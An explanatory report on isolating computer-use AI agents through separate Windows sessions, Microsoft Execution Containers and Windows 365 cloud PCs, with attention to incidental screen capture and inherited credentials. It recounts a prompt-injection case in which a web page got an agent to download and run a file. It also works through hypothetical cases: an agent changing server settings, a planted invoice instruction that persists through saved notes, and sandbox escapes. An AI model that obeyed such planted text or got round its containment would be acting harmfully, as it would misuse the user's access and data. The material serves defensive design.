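# Separate desktops, cloud PCs and hosted browsers for AI agents at work

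## Why give an AI agent a computer of its own?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Companies use these agents mostly for programs that have no programming interface, such as an old accounting client or an internal dashboard. The agent needs a desktop or a browser to work in. This can be the employee's own, with everything the employee has open, or a separate one, which could be a second desktop on the same PC, a Windows desktop in a data centre, or a browser on a provider's server.

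A separate desktop hides the employee's open windows from the agent, but it does not by itself remove the agent's access to saved passwords, shared folders or the internet. A company can isolate the machine thoroughly without limiting the accounts, data and network it can reach at all.

### The screenshot loop

An ordinary program connects the AI model to the computer. It takes the screenshots and turns the model's replies into mouse and keyboard input, so the model never controls the computer directly. The steps below follow *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models.

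1. The program sends the model the user's task in words.
2. The model replies with a request for an action. At the start this may be nothing more than a screenshot.
3. The program captures the full display and sends the image to the model.
4. The model works out from the image what to do next and returns an action, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down.
5. The program carries out the click on the real display and captures the next screenshot.
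6. The cycle repeats until the model answers in text without asking for a further action, or until it reaches a limit on rounds that the developer has set.

Claude can choose among 17 actions. One of them, zoom, returns part of the screen at full resolution, so that small print such as file names and tab titles is legible. A single reply can contain several actions (click, type, take a screenshot) and can complete a whole transaction. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to confirm important steps to put that check before each action.

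Anthropic's sample code resends the whole conversation, including earlier screenshots, on every round. For its newest models, Anthropic advises developers not to remove old screenshots, because doing so invalidates the model's later reasoning. A customer's address that was on the screen for two seconds in the second round can therefore still be part of the request in the fortieth.

OpenAI's developer guide describes the same exchange, in which a program sends the model a task, executes the actions the model returns, and sends back a screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, the company now recommends having the model write a short script to operate the interface, which the program then runs. The program still sends screenshots back to the model.

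### What the loop picks up on an employee's desktop

Suppose a customer-service employee asks an agent to copy a delivery date from a supplier's website into an order form. The screen also shows another customer's record from the last call, a chat notification and a browser tab with a clinic's name in its title. The model receives all of this along with the delivery date, even though there was no attack and the agent did exactly what the employee asked.

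Incidental capture, as used here, is the recording of screen contents that the task did not need. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) study it on phones in *CAPED*, where an agent sending one beach photo to a friend also sees recent contacts, message previews and other people's pictures. The problem is arguably worse on desktops, because windows overlap and change while the agent works. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that share a computer with their user, describes an agent that wants to inspect a product page in a background tab, requests a screenshot of the desktop, and receives an unrelated login page.

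Shen and colleagues built a filter to blank out private details before the image leaves the machine. In a test of 28 tasks with planted private details, their weighted measure of leakage on successful runs fell from 0.766 to 0.268. But on a broader set of 116 ordinary phone tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it.

The results for PCs are much less encouraging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIGuard-Bench*, marked the private regions in 4,080 screenshots from phones and PCs and asked eight models to find them. On average, the models found 13.5% of the private items on PC screenshots, against 52.9% on Android. A filter that misses most private items is a weak first defence, at least for now. Giving the agent a separate desktop that has never held the customer's record avoids the need to filter that record out.

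Some products run on the user's own desktop. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for one of them, warns that Claude can see anything visible on the screen or in approved apps, and that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". It advises users to close sensitive files first. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a narrower version for programmers on macOS, which hides the user's other apps while the agent works and leaves the terminal window out of the screenshots. Anthropic offers neither version on its Team or Enterprise plans.

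### What the agent inherits

An employee's PC also holds proof of who the employee is, mainly in cookies, small pieces of data that a browser sends to a website so that the user doesn't have to enter a password again. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on attacks against browser agents, points out that these cookies authenticate the agent's requests as the user's on every site where the user has signed in. This also affects the company's own records. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that when an agent inherits a user's session, later logs don't show whether the agent or the user took an action.

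*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) calls this inheritance "ambient authority". The paper lists browser cookies, access keys for servers, personal files and connections to internal services among the things a desktop commonly contains. In its measurements on a standard set of desktop tasks, the unprotected machine exposed more than 100,000 files, and the agent touched orders of magnitude fewer. Most of those files are presumably harmless parts of the operating system, so the count overstates the danger. Still, the agent has far more access than the task requires, and an error can affect any of it, for example by overwriting a document, deleting a folder or changing a system setting.

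A separate computer also keeps a person and an agent from getting in each other's way. The programmers' version of Claude allows only one session at a time to control the machine, and it hides the user's other apps until the agent has finished its turn. Microsoft's announcement of cloud desktops for agents, *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), gives this as one reason agents should have their own environments, "without burdening human users by sharing environments".

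### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the user's request, a screenshot and a downloaded file all enter the model's context with, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* puts it, "no record of origin", so a sentence on a web page can pass for an order from the user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) calls the indirect kind cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, and lists data theft and malware installation as possible results. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) recounts an early example. After Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger set up a web page that asked the computer to download a file called Support Tool and launch it, and the agent did both. A separate machine does not stop the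 model from obeying such a page, but it can limit what the agent can reach when it does.

### Five ways to separate an agent

Five terms recur in the products, and vendors do not always keep them apart.

- A virtual machine (VM) is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the other VMs on the same hardware.
- A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine underneath. It is lighter than a VM, and a flaw in that shared kernel can open a way out.
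- A Windows session is one signed-in account's desktop, running programs and clipboard. Several sessions can run on one PC, and they too share its kernel.
- A cloud desktop is a full desktop on a VM in a provider's data centre, which the user sees as a stream. Microsoft's version is the Cloud PC.
- A hosted browser is a browser on a provider's remote machine. The agent drives it, and the user watches it as a stream.

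Microsoft's agent workspace, a separate session in which an agent can work on a user's PC, shows the trade-off between efficiency and isolation. Microsoft describes the workspace as more efficient than a full VM for common operations while "still providing security isolation", but does not claim that it isolates as well as a VM. Huang and colleagues say that VMs provide strong isolation but that copies of them are expensive.

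### Where the designs come from

Companies used most of this technology before they had agents. With a virtual desktop, a company runs an employee's desktop on a server and sends only the picture to the employee's device, so a stolen laptop need not contain the company's files. With remote browser isolation, a browser on a server opens each web page and runs its code, and the employee receives an image or a cleaned-up copy. A malicious page then attacks a disposable browser instead of the employee's computer. Microsoft began selling virtual desktops by subscription in 2021 under the name Windows 365, and it now runs its desktops for agents on the same kind of virtual machines, with the same management tools.

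Virtual desktops guarded against lost devices and careless users, and isolated browsers guarded against hostile web pages. But an agent combines the risks of a careless user and a hostile page, because it reads the page and can then act on its contents with a user's access rights.

When Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, customers had to supply the computer. Willison tried it that day by running a single command, which started a ready-made Linux desktop in a container on his Mac and a web page for watching the agent work. In *Computer use (beta)*, its guide to that first version, Anthropic recommended using a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges, withholding sensitive data such as login details, limiting internet access to an allow list of domains, and having a human confirm decisions with real consequences. OpenAI now similarly tells developers to use an isolated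 browser or VM with an allow list of sites and actions, and Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* restricts the tool to virtual machines "with no access to sensitive data or critical resources".

Three months later, OpenAI took over the customer's part of the work. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 23 January 2025) presented an agent with its own remote browser, available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user could take control of the browser at any point, and OpenAI trained the agent to hand over control for logins and payment details. OpenAI said Operator did not take screenshots of what the user entered during a takeover. In July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT as its agent mode.

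### Four boundaries

Anthropic's 2024 list covers the machine, the data and the network separately. It omits the screen, which hardly matters with a fresh container because a new desktop has nothing of the employee's on it. Once agents work on or next to an employee's PC, the screen needs its own entry. That makes four boundaries, and a design may include any of them without the others.

| Boundary | What it settles | What can happen without it |
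|---|---|---|
| Screen | Whether the agent's screenshots can include the employee's display | A notification or an open customer record goes to the model |
| Machine | Whether the agent's programs run on a different computer, with its own kernel and disk | A bad download or a deleted folder damages the employee's PC |
| Account | Whose rights the agent uses, and so which files and applications it can open | The agent reads the employee's mail, and the logs name the employee |
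| Network | Which addresses the machine can contact, inside the company and outside it | The agent sends data to a stranger's server or opens an internal system |

The programmers' version of Claude hides other apps, which provides part of the screen boundary, but it has no machine boundary. Operator had both, because its browser ran on a remote machine and showed nothing of the user's desktop. But its design invited the user to take over and sign in to sites. Once the user had signed in to a webmail site, the remote browser held that session and the agent could keep working in it, so the account boundary was gone.

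The network boundary is the easiest to forget, since an agent needs internet access for most web tasks. Security staff enforce this boundary through egress control, which means rules on which outside addresses a machine may contact. An agent with its own account on a clean VM can still post a document to any website the VM can reach. If the document came from a folder the company deliberately shared with the agent, none of the other three boundaries prevents this.

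The sections that follow test each design against these four boundaries, beginning with the one that stays on the employee's own PC.

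## How does Windows keep an agent apart from the user on the same PC?

Windows has two overlapping ways to keep an agent apart from the user. Agent workspace, which Microsoft announced in October 2025, gives an agent its own signed-in desktop on the employee's PC. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft released for general use on 7 October 2026, is a Windows layer that enforces declared limits on an agent's access to files, applications and the network. One kind of MXC container is also a separate Windows session, so the two products are easy to confuse.

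### Agent workspace

Only an administrator can turn on agent workspace. The switch, "Experimental agentic features", is in the Settings app under System > AI Components and is off by default. Once on, it applies to everyone who uses the PC, including standard users. It lets Windows create accounts and workspaces for agents, but doesn't add any AI itself. One such agent is Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent in preview that clicks and types in ordinary programs.

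Each agent works under its own local account, in a separate session with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes this as a standard account, which has no administrator rights. An employee can share a folder with the account as they would with a colleague who uses the same PC. Each agent has its own permissions, so sharing a folder with one does not give other agents access.

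If an employee asks such an agent to rename a batch of scanned invoices, the agent opens the files on its own desktop, and the model receives screenshots of that desktop. The employee can keep working, check the agent's progress, and take over at any time. A chat message that arrives during the task appears on the employee's desktop, not the agent's. Microsoft claims only that the workspace limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop activity, and does not promise complete separation.

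Some of the bugs that Microsoft lists for the preview show that Windows treats the agent as a second user. An employee who shuts down the PC during a Copilot Actions conversation may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC". The PC also stays awake while such a conversation is active. In companies that use Endpoint Privilege Management, a tool for controlling administrator rights, leftover profiles for the agent accounts can pile up in the Windows users folder after the agent has finished. Microsoft says it is working on a fix.

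Agents can also use connectors, small programs that give them access to an app's data or functions without using the screen. Starting with preview build 26100.7344, Windows by default runs connectors listed in its on-device registry inside the agent workspace, and it asks the user for permission before an agent runs them.

### Which files and applications the agent can open

A Windows user's files are in a profile folder, normally C:\Users followed by the user's name. An agent's account has limited access to this folder, but it can get permission to read and change files in six "known folders" inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. This still applies if the user has moved these folders elsewhere on the disk.

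In the first preview builds, Windows granted this access whenever the feature was on, and users could limit it only by turning the feature off. Since build 26100.7344, they can set it for each agent on a Settings page with three choices.

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the six folders whenever it needs to.
- **Ask every time:** Windows asks the user for permission when the agent needs the folders.
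- **Never allow:** Windows denies the agent's requests for the folders.

By default, Windows prompts the user before giving an agent access to the six folders. This is a clear improvement on the first builds, but as Microsoft describes it, the choice still covers all six as a group. An employee who chooses "Allow always" so that an agent can tidy up Downloads also gives it access to Documents. For many employees, Documents, Desktop and Downloads together hold most of their work.

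The list leaves out AppData, the part of the profile where browsers on Windows normally keep their cookies. Unlike an agent on the employee's own desktop, an agent in its own workspace therefore does not start out signed in to the employee's websites. It can still read passwords the employee has saved in a text file in Documents.

Even if the six folders are set to "Never allow", an agent account can open any folder shared with all authenticated users, meaning every account that has signed in to Windows. Microsoft's example is the public user profile. If IT staff once gave every account on a shared PC access to a folder of scanned contracts, the agent can open the contracts too.

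By default, the agent can also use every application that is available to all users of the PC. An administrator can narrow this by installing an application only for specific people or only for the agents. On a PC where IT has installed everything for all users, which is common, the agent that renames invoices can also start the accounting client. The client runs under the agent's account, so it should not open with the employee's saved login. But if the client keeps its data in a folder that every account can read, the agent may be able to read that data without the login.

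Of the four boundaries, agent workspace provides most of the screen boundary and part of the account boundary. It has no machine boundary, because the agent's programs run on the same Windows installation and disk as the user's. Microsoft's description mentions no rules on which internet addresses the agent can contact.

### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

MXC includes network rules, but employees cannot turn it on themselves. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (October 2026) explains that MXC has no switch in Settings and no app in the Microsoft Store. Developers have to build it into their agent products, and an agent without it still runs with the user's full rights.

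The basic idea in Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, is that an agent cannot be its own security authority. The process has four steps.

1. The developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a piece of work needs.
2. The agent product hands MXC the policy, the command to run and the type of container.
3. MXC translates the policy into the controls that this type of container has.
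4. The operating system enforces the controls while the work runs. The policy is out of the agent's reach, so the agent cannot give itself more access.

The developer also decides what goes into the container. It can be a script that the model has just written, a plugin, or the entire agent. Whatever stays outside keeps the user's rights. The French technology site Clubic notes that the protection in the October release covers only products that have adopted MXC, and only the tasks that they isolate.

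There are four types of container.

**Process containers** are the lightest option. They restrict a single program, and any programs it starts, within the user's own session. They suit coding agents, which run many short pieces of generated code and need the results quickly. They work on Windows, macOS and Linux.

**Session containers** exist only on Windows. They give the agent a separate account and session, much as agent workspace does. They suit long tasks and tasks that use graphical programs.

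**WSL containers** run Linux tools through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), the part of Windows that runs Linux programs. They are also a Windows feature in their own right, which Microsoft released in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026).

**Micro-VMs** are small, fast-starting virtual machines for riskier work, such as running untrusted code or processing sensitive data. They are still experimental.

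A computer-use agent needs a desktop, so the session container is the type that matters most here. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the post that introduced the preview in June, this container separates the agent's desktop, clipboard, input devices, user interface and active sessions from the user's. The agent therefore cannot paste a password the employee has copied, or click or type in the employee's windows. A program in the agent's session also cannot put a fake login box on the employee's screen. The session runs under its own account, and Windows attributes everything the agent does to that account. The account can be a local one or an identity from Entra, Microsoft's directory service.

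A process container has no separate desktop. The June preview let developers restrict a program's access to the clipboard and the display, but they have to set those restrictions correctly, whereas a separate session starts with an empty clipboard and an empty screen.

In June, session containers were of little use to computer-use agents. Microsoft said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which run programs in the background without a desktop that an agent could capture in screenshots or click on. By October this seems to have changed. Clubic describes session containers as having their own graphical environment in which agents can interact with applications, and ilSoftware.it says they are for agents that have to use a graphical interface. Both are press accounts, so a company should test its own agent before relying on this. It is less clear whether an employee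 can watch such a session live and take it over, as agent workspace allows.

In June, session containers were experimental and needed a test build of Windows from Microsoft's Insider programme. In October, ilSoftware.it listed their minimum builds as 26100.9550 for Windows 11 24H2, 26200.9550 for 25H2 and 26300.9550 for 26H2. Process containers run on slightly older builds of 24H2 and 25H2.

### A policy for one agent

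Microsoft's release announcement gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent must be able to change the website's files and use the development tools. It may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it should not change that configuration. A policy for this agent could look like the one below, which uses field names from the sample code in the June preview and made-up folders.

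```
filesystem: {
  readwritePaths: ['C:\\work\\website'],
  readonlyPaths:  ['C:\\work\\server-config', 'C:\\tools'],
},
network: { allowOutbound: false },
timeoutMs: 30000
```

The first entry lets the agent's code read and change everything in the website folder. The second gives it read-only access to the server configuration and the tools. The network line stops it from contacting any outside address, and the last line limits each run to 30 seconds. The policy does not list the employee's Documents folder, so the agent's code cannot open it.

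Suppose the updated site fails a test, and the model concludes that the quickest fix is to change a server setting. It writes a script to do this, which runs in the container. Windows blocks the script from saving the new setting, whether the model misunderstood the task or followed an instruction planted in a file. The model can then look for the fault in the website's own files or report that it is stuck. If the developer's only safeguard had been a prompt telling the model to leave the server alone, the live site's safety would have depended on the model following it.

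Under this policy, the agent can still delete every page in the website folder, because it has write access to it. It also cannot download a software package that the site needs, because it has no network connection. If the developer then allowed all outgoing connections, the same code could send the server configuration to any address on the internet. A list of permitted addresses would be better. The June preview did not yet support filtering by address on Windows, but the October announcement includes network destinations among the settings a developer can define.

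Writing such a list takes trial and error, because an agent that lacks one necessary file may stop working. According to Clubic, MXC has three modes to help with this.

- **Enforcement** blocks every operation that the policy does not permit. It is the mode for normal use.
- **Learning** blocks the same operations, and also writes each refused attempt to a report. The developer can see from the report which permissions are missing.
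- **Permissive** lets the operations through and records them. It shows everything the agent would use, but in this mode the policy protects nothing. Other Windows protections, such as ordinary file permissions, still apply.

The reports exist only for process containers on Windows. A developer who puts a computer-use agent in a session container needs another way to find out why the agent got stuck.

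There is also an audit command that records what a tool accesses and writes a policy from the results. According to personal notes on the project, titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, this command turns the sandbox off while it runs, and Microsoft tells developers never to use it on untrusted code.

Microsoft says GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and a few other products already support MXC, and it expects Anthropic's Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity to follow. A product can support MXC without always having containment on. In the GitHub Copilot app, according to ilSoftware.it, the user has to turn on a setting called "Sandbox new sessions" for each project.

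### How strong are the walls?

A separate session differs from a VM mainly in that it shares a kernel with the employee's programs. The kernel enforces the separation between accounts and sessions, so an attacker who gains full control of it can bypass the separate account, desktop and clipboard.

An attacker who takes over a VM's kernel controls only that VM and still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the employee's Windows. Hypervisors have had flaws too, but they give programs inside the VM far fewer ways to attack them than a complete operating system gives the programs it runs.

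| Design | What it shares with the employee's Windows | What an escape takes |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Kernel and session | A kernel flaw, or a policy that permits too much |
| Agent workspace or session container | Kernel, but not the session or account | A kernel flaw, or a folder that is open to all accounts |
| WSL container | Any Windows files the developer makes available; Linux has its own kernel in a light VM | A flaw in the hypervisor, or misuse of the shared files |
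| Micro-VM | Hardware, through the hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor, or misuse of anything the developer shares with it |
| Full VM on the same PC | Hardware, through the hypervisor | The same |

For many companies, the second half of each entry in the last column is probably the bigger worry, because folders that too many accounts can open are common, while kernel flaws are rare and valuable. A VM doesn't protect those folders either if the developer connects them to it.

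Microsoft uses sessions anyway because it says they are more efficient than a full VM, which has to start and run a second copy of Windows. An agent workspace uses the copy that is already running, and its use of memory and processor time rises and falls with the agent's activity. Microsoft compares the workspace with Windows Sandbox, which opens a temporary desktop in a VM, but its support page gives no measurements. The argument is still plausible for an ordinary office laptop, where a second copy of Windows would take memory from the employee's own programs.

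Microsoft makes the opposite argument for micro-VMs. In its June post, it cites research on language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes, and calls for something as light as a process container but with stronger isolation. According to the personal notes on MXC, one of the two experimental micro-VMs is documented as taking about 100 milliseconds to start running code and using about 100 MB of memory. If those figures are accurate, efficiency is less of a reason to choose weaker containers. But these micro-VMs run code in a stripped-down system, so they cannot replace a session for an agent that has to operate a Windows accounting client.

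During the preview, Microsoft warned in June on the introductory page (README) of its public code repository that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It added that the policies MXC generated were "overly permissive" in some known cases. A security boundary is a separation that Microsoft promises to defend, by treating any way across it as a security flaw and fixing it. InfoQ (2026) reported in the same month that some early commentators were also wary of treating MXC as a finished security product.

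This contrasts oddly with agent workspace. When Microsoft announced that feature in October 2025, it said the workspace rested on "recognized security boundaries" that it would defend under its usual criteria. Both statements can probably be true, because separate accounts and sessions are old parts of Windows with a long record of security fixes, while MXC was new code that set up its own rules on top of them.

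According to the personal notes, Microsoft removed the warning from the README on 6 October 2026, one day before general availability, without changing any of the container types at the same time. Some gaps had closed since June. For example, process containers on Windows now enforce lists of forbidden folders, which the early preview could not do. The notes still describe MXC as protection against accidents rather than against a determined attacker.

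That seems the right way to treat it for now, because removing a warning is a much weaker signal than promising to defend the boundary, and outside testing has barely started. The notes also summarise a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News two days after the release. One commenter had almost no confidence in the code after reading its documentation. Another claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked. These comments don't prove much, and because the product is so new, the lack of a published escape doesn't either.

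### What a company can manage centrally

Agent workspace is still a preview. Microsoft's support page, last updated in December 2025, calls it experimental and says that later releases will bring stricter rules for agent accounts. In October 2026, ilSoftware.it still described agent workspaces as experimental and told readers not to confuse them with MXC, which it presents as the more general system. The session container now does much of what agent workspace does, so merging agent workspace into MXC would make sense, but Microsoft has kept the two separate so far.

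Microsoft released the MXC containers before the tools to manage them. A developer can write a policy today, but an IT department also wants to set its own limits on every PC, whatever the developer has permitted. Two Microsoft products are supposed to provide this: Intune, a device-management service that sends settings to PCs, and Agent 365, which gives administrators an overview of their agents. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported the day after the release that Microsoft had left both the Intune policies and the identity controls for later.

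The Intune policies have since appeared in a limited form, which Nair (2026) describes in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* as a private preview on 20 November. An administrator creates a policy under "Agent containment (Preview)" in the endpoint security part of the Intune admin centre. The administrator can apply it to all known agents that use MXC or only to selected ones, and then sets folders to deny, read-only or read-write.

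Nair also gives an example of why companies want this. Many use Conditional Access, a set of Entra rules that can block an employee from company data when the PC does not meet security requirements. A blocked employee might get around the restriction by asking an AI agent to fetch the same information from the inbox. A folder rule alone would not stop an agent from reading mail online, so Entra also has to distinguish the agent from the employee.

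The controls stood as follows in the latest accounts from each product.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Intune folder rules for MXC process containers | Private preview in November 2026 |
| Intune folder rules for MXC session containers | Not part of that preview |
| Intune settings to turn WSL containers off, or to limit them to approved sources | Released in September 2026 |
| Entra identities that tell a local agent's activity from the user's | Announced as coming "soon" in October 2026 |
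| Agent 365 management of MXC containers on PCs | Announced as coming "soon" in October 2026 |

The second row matters most for computer-use agents. An agent that needs its own desktop runs in a session container, but the preview covers only process containers. A company that wants to use session containers on employees' PCs therefore has to rely on each developer's policy and manage folder permissions and installed applications carefully itself.

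WSL containers are further along. Help Net Security reports that an administrator can restrict developers to container images from approved servers. Microsoft's security software, Defender, can show which programs, files and network connections a container uses and link them to the PC it runs on.

Companies can at least try to find agents that do not use MXC. Customers in Microsoft's Frontier early-access programme can see which PCs run OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, and can use Intune to block the common ways of starting it. Microsoft plans to extend detection to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and Claude Code.

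Conditional Access rules made for agents already exist, but on Microsoft's cloud desktops. Microsoft introduced them in June 2026, the same week it released Windows 365 for Agents.

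## How does a cloud PC for agents work, from checkout to reset?

Windows 365 for Agents is a Microsoft service that lends an AI agent a Windows desktop in Microsoft's cloud, usually for one piece of work, and resets the machine afterwards. The desktop, called a Cloud PC, runs on its own VM and shows none of the employee's windows, so it has a complete screen boundary and the machine boundary that agent workspace lacks. Microsoft says the impact of a compromise stays within "a disposable cloud instance", which is true of damage to the machine. But the agent can also sign in to the company's applications from the Cloud PC, and a reset does not repair damage to those applications.

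Microsoft runs the VMs in its own Azure subscription, and the customer manages them through Intune, according to Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026). A session has five phases, which Microsoft describes in *Agent session lifecycle* on its documentation site, Microsoft Learn.

| Phase | What happens | Component | Microsoft's name for it |
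|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | IT staff set up a group of machines | The pool and its provisioning policy | Computer-Create |
| Acquire | The agent product reserves one machine | The checkout call | Computer-Get |
| Connect | The agent, and a person if needed, get a channel to the machine | The tool server, the client inside the VM and the screen-share channel | Computer-Do, Computer-See and Computer-Take Control |
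| Act | The agent works on the desktop | The same components | The same |
| Release | The product hands the machine back and Microsoft resets it | The check-in call | Computer-Get |

Suppose a company wants an agent to enter supplier invoices into an old accounting client every night.

### Prepare: the pool

An administrator starts by creating a provisioning policy in the Intune admin centre. Each policy represents one Cloud PC pool, the group of machines that agents borrow from. According to Microsoft's *Create provisioning policy agents*, the main choices are:

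- **Number of machines:** between 1 and 200 that are always available.
- **Geography:** the part of the world in which the machines run.
- **Agents:** the ones that may use the pool. The administrator has to add them individually, because the policy does not accept user groups.
- **Image:** the copy of Windows, with its programs, that goes onto every machine. Microsoft supplies standard images, but this company needs a custom one that includes the accounting client.

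Microsoft then takes around 20 to 30 minutes to provision the machines. It also offers on-demand Cloud PCs, which Microsoft provisions for each task.

The image deserves more care than the other settings because every session starts from it. If someone leaves a password in a text file on the custom image, every agent that checks out a machine can find it, and resets won't remove it.

A clean machine can also be out of date. When an administrator edits the policy, some changes reach existing machines only after the administrator reprovisions the pool, and Microsoft's *Cloud PC agent pools* warns that Windows 365 does not do this automatically. If the company puts a corrected accounting client on the image but forgets to reprovision, each reset presumably brings back the old client.

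### Acquire: the checkout call

The agent application is the program that contains the model and the code around it. It runs outside the Cloud PC and needs only three kinds of request to borrow a machine, use it and give it back. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* documents them. In shortened form they are:

```
POST    /api/pools/{poolId}/sessions     borrow a Cloud PC
POST    {computerUrl}/mcp                operate it
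DELETE  /api/sessions/{sessionId}        give it back
```

When the night's invoices are ready, the application sends the first request, the checkout call. Microsoft reserves a free machine from the pool and returns a session number and two addresses, one for operating the machine and one for watching it. This may take up to 30 seconds. Extra details in the call determine whose identity the session uses.

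The application can attach its own random identifier to the call. If the connection drops and the application tries again with the same identifier, Microsoft does not reserve a second machine.

### Connect: the tool server and the client in the VM

The application operates the desktop through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. In a short opening exchange, the server reports its capabilities. The application can then request the list of tools. A relay carries each request to a small client program inside the VM, which performs the click or takes the screenshot.

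The application outside the cloud PC and the client inside it share the work that a single program does in the basic screenshot loop. The model and its conversation history stay with the application, so resetting the cloud PC does not clear them.

### Act: what the agent can do, and for how long

The agent enters each invoice by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. It can also run commands, control the browser directly, and read the names of buttons and fields through the accessibility functions that Windows provides for screen readers. Microsoft restricts commands to an approved list, protects system processes and records the agent's actions.

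A session has no maximum length, but it ends after 30 minutes without activity, and Microsoft then resets the machine. An agent that has to wait longer, for example for a manager's approval, can keep its session open for days by sending a small request at least once every 30 minutes. Microsoft suggests requesting the screen size.

If a session ends unexpectedly, unsaved work on the machine is lost. Microsoft tells developers to save progress outside the Cloud PC at regular intervals, so that the agent can check out another and continue from the last saved point. Sign-in tokens also expire, so the application has to renew them during a long job.

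Long sessions weaken the isolation between tasks because the machine starts clean for each session, not for each task. If the agent processes 300 invoices from 80 suppliers in one session, a malicious file from the first supplier can still be on the machine when the agent opens the last supplier's invoice. The company could use a new session for each supplier. At up to 30 seconds per checkout, 80 sessions would add at most 40 minutes of waiting, which is tolerable for a job that runs overnight.

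### Watching and taking over

A person can watch the agent through a viewer that the developer builds into the application's web page. The viewer shows the Cloud PC's desktop as live video. It has a view-only mode and an interactive mode, which also lets the person use their mouse and keyboard on the Cloud PC.

People take over mainly to make a decision or enter login details, then return control to the agent. For instance, if the accounting client requires a one-time code, a clerk can type it in and let the agent continue.

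Microsoft never rejects a request for control from an interactive viewer. In its words, "The most recent caller always wins", so if two clerks are watching the same session, either can take the mouse from the other at any moment. The developer therefore has to decide carefully who gets an interactive viewer.

The agent stays connected when the clerk takes over, because both channels lead to the same session. Microsoft's instructions for the viewer include no step that pauses the agent's screenshots. To give the clerk the privacy that OpenAI promised for takeovers in Operator, a developer should make the application stop requesting screenshots until the clerk has finished.

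A long pause could then reach the 30-minute limit. According to the lifecycle page, only requests to the tool server count as activity, but the API overview also includes requests from the viewer. Until Microsoft clears this up, it is safer for the application to repeatedly request the screen size during a takeover, which keeps the session open without sending the model a picture of the desktop.

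### Release: what a reset removes

After the agent enters the last invoice, the application sends the check-in call. Microsoft accepts the request at once and cleans up afterwards, so its reply does not prove that the reset has finished. Microsoft can also end a session if a policy requires it or the session has been idle too long.

The Cloud PC then returns to the state in which Microsoft provisioned it and becomes available to the next agent. If it failed a health check during the session, Microsoft quarantines and replaces it. The stated aim is to keep the pool healthy, which seems to mean removing faulty machines, so a health check might not catch a hacked one.

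The release destroys all the session's credentials and tokens, according to Microsoft's *Security overview*. Even before that, Microsoft's *Agent authentication model* explains, the tokens work only on the machine that received them, so a thief could not use a copied token on another computer. Downloaded files, newly installed programs and the browser's cookies, history and open tabs should also disappear, since none of them were on the machine when Microsoft provisioned it.

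But the reset reaches only the Cloud PC. After a night of invoices, the position would be roughly this.

| What the agent did | What the reset removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded invoices from a mailbox | The copies on the Cloud PC | The emails in the mailbox |
| Signed in to a supplier's website | The cookies in the browser | The account, which the agent can use again in the next session |
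| Entered a wrong amount | Any local copy of the entry | The wrong amount in the accounting system |
| Sent a supplier an email | Any draft on the Cloud PC | The message in the supplier's inbox |
| Took screenshots | Any copies on the Cloud PC | The images that the application has already sent to the model |

The third and fourth rows will probably cause the most trouble. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new cloud PCs place AI agents under enterprise controls* (2026), Gidi Cohen argues that the larger risk for companies is data exposure in autonomous workflows, since agents can send emails, update records and publish content without constant human oversight. A company needs other protections against these mistakes, such as a clerk's approval before a payment or a way to restore old versions of records.

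An attack can also survive the reset through the agent's notes. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent copies it into the progress notes it saves outside the machine. If the agent later continues from those notes on a fresh Cloud PC, it will read the planted instruction again. Developers should therefore keep saved progress as simple as possible, such as a list of the invoice numbers already entered.

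A reset can also destroy evidence. If a malicious program ran on the Cloud PC, investigators may no longer have a disk to examine and will depend on logs kept elsewhere. According to Microsoft's *Identity security*, Agent 365 records the original request and the agent's actions, Entra records sign-ins, Defender records security alerts, and Purview, Microsoft's data-governance service, records data access. These logs are also the company's best chance of finding and correcting the wrong entries.

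### The Copilot Studio version

Many companies will first use these machines through Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without much programming. After adding the computer-use tool to an agent, the builder can create a Cloud PC pool from the tool's list of machines. The builder names and describes the pool and decides whether everyone in the same environment (a separate workspace for a team's apps and data) may run agents on it. Setup can take up to 30 minutes.

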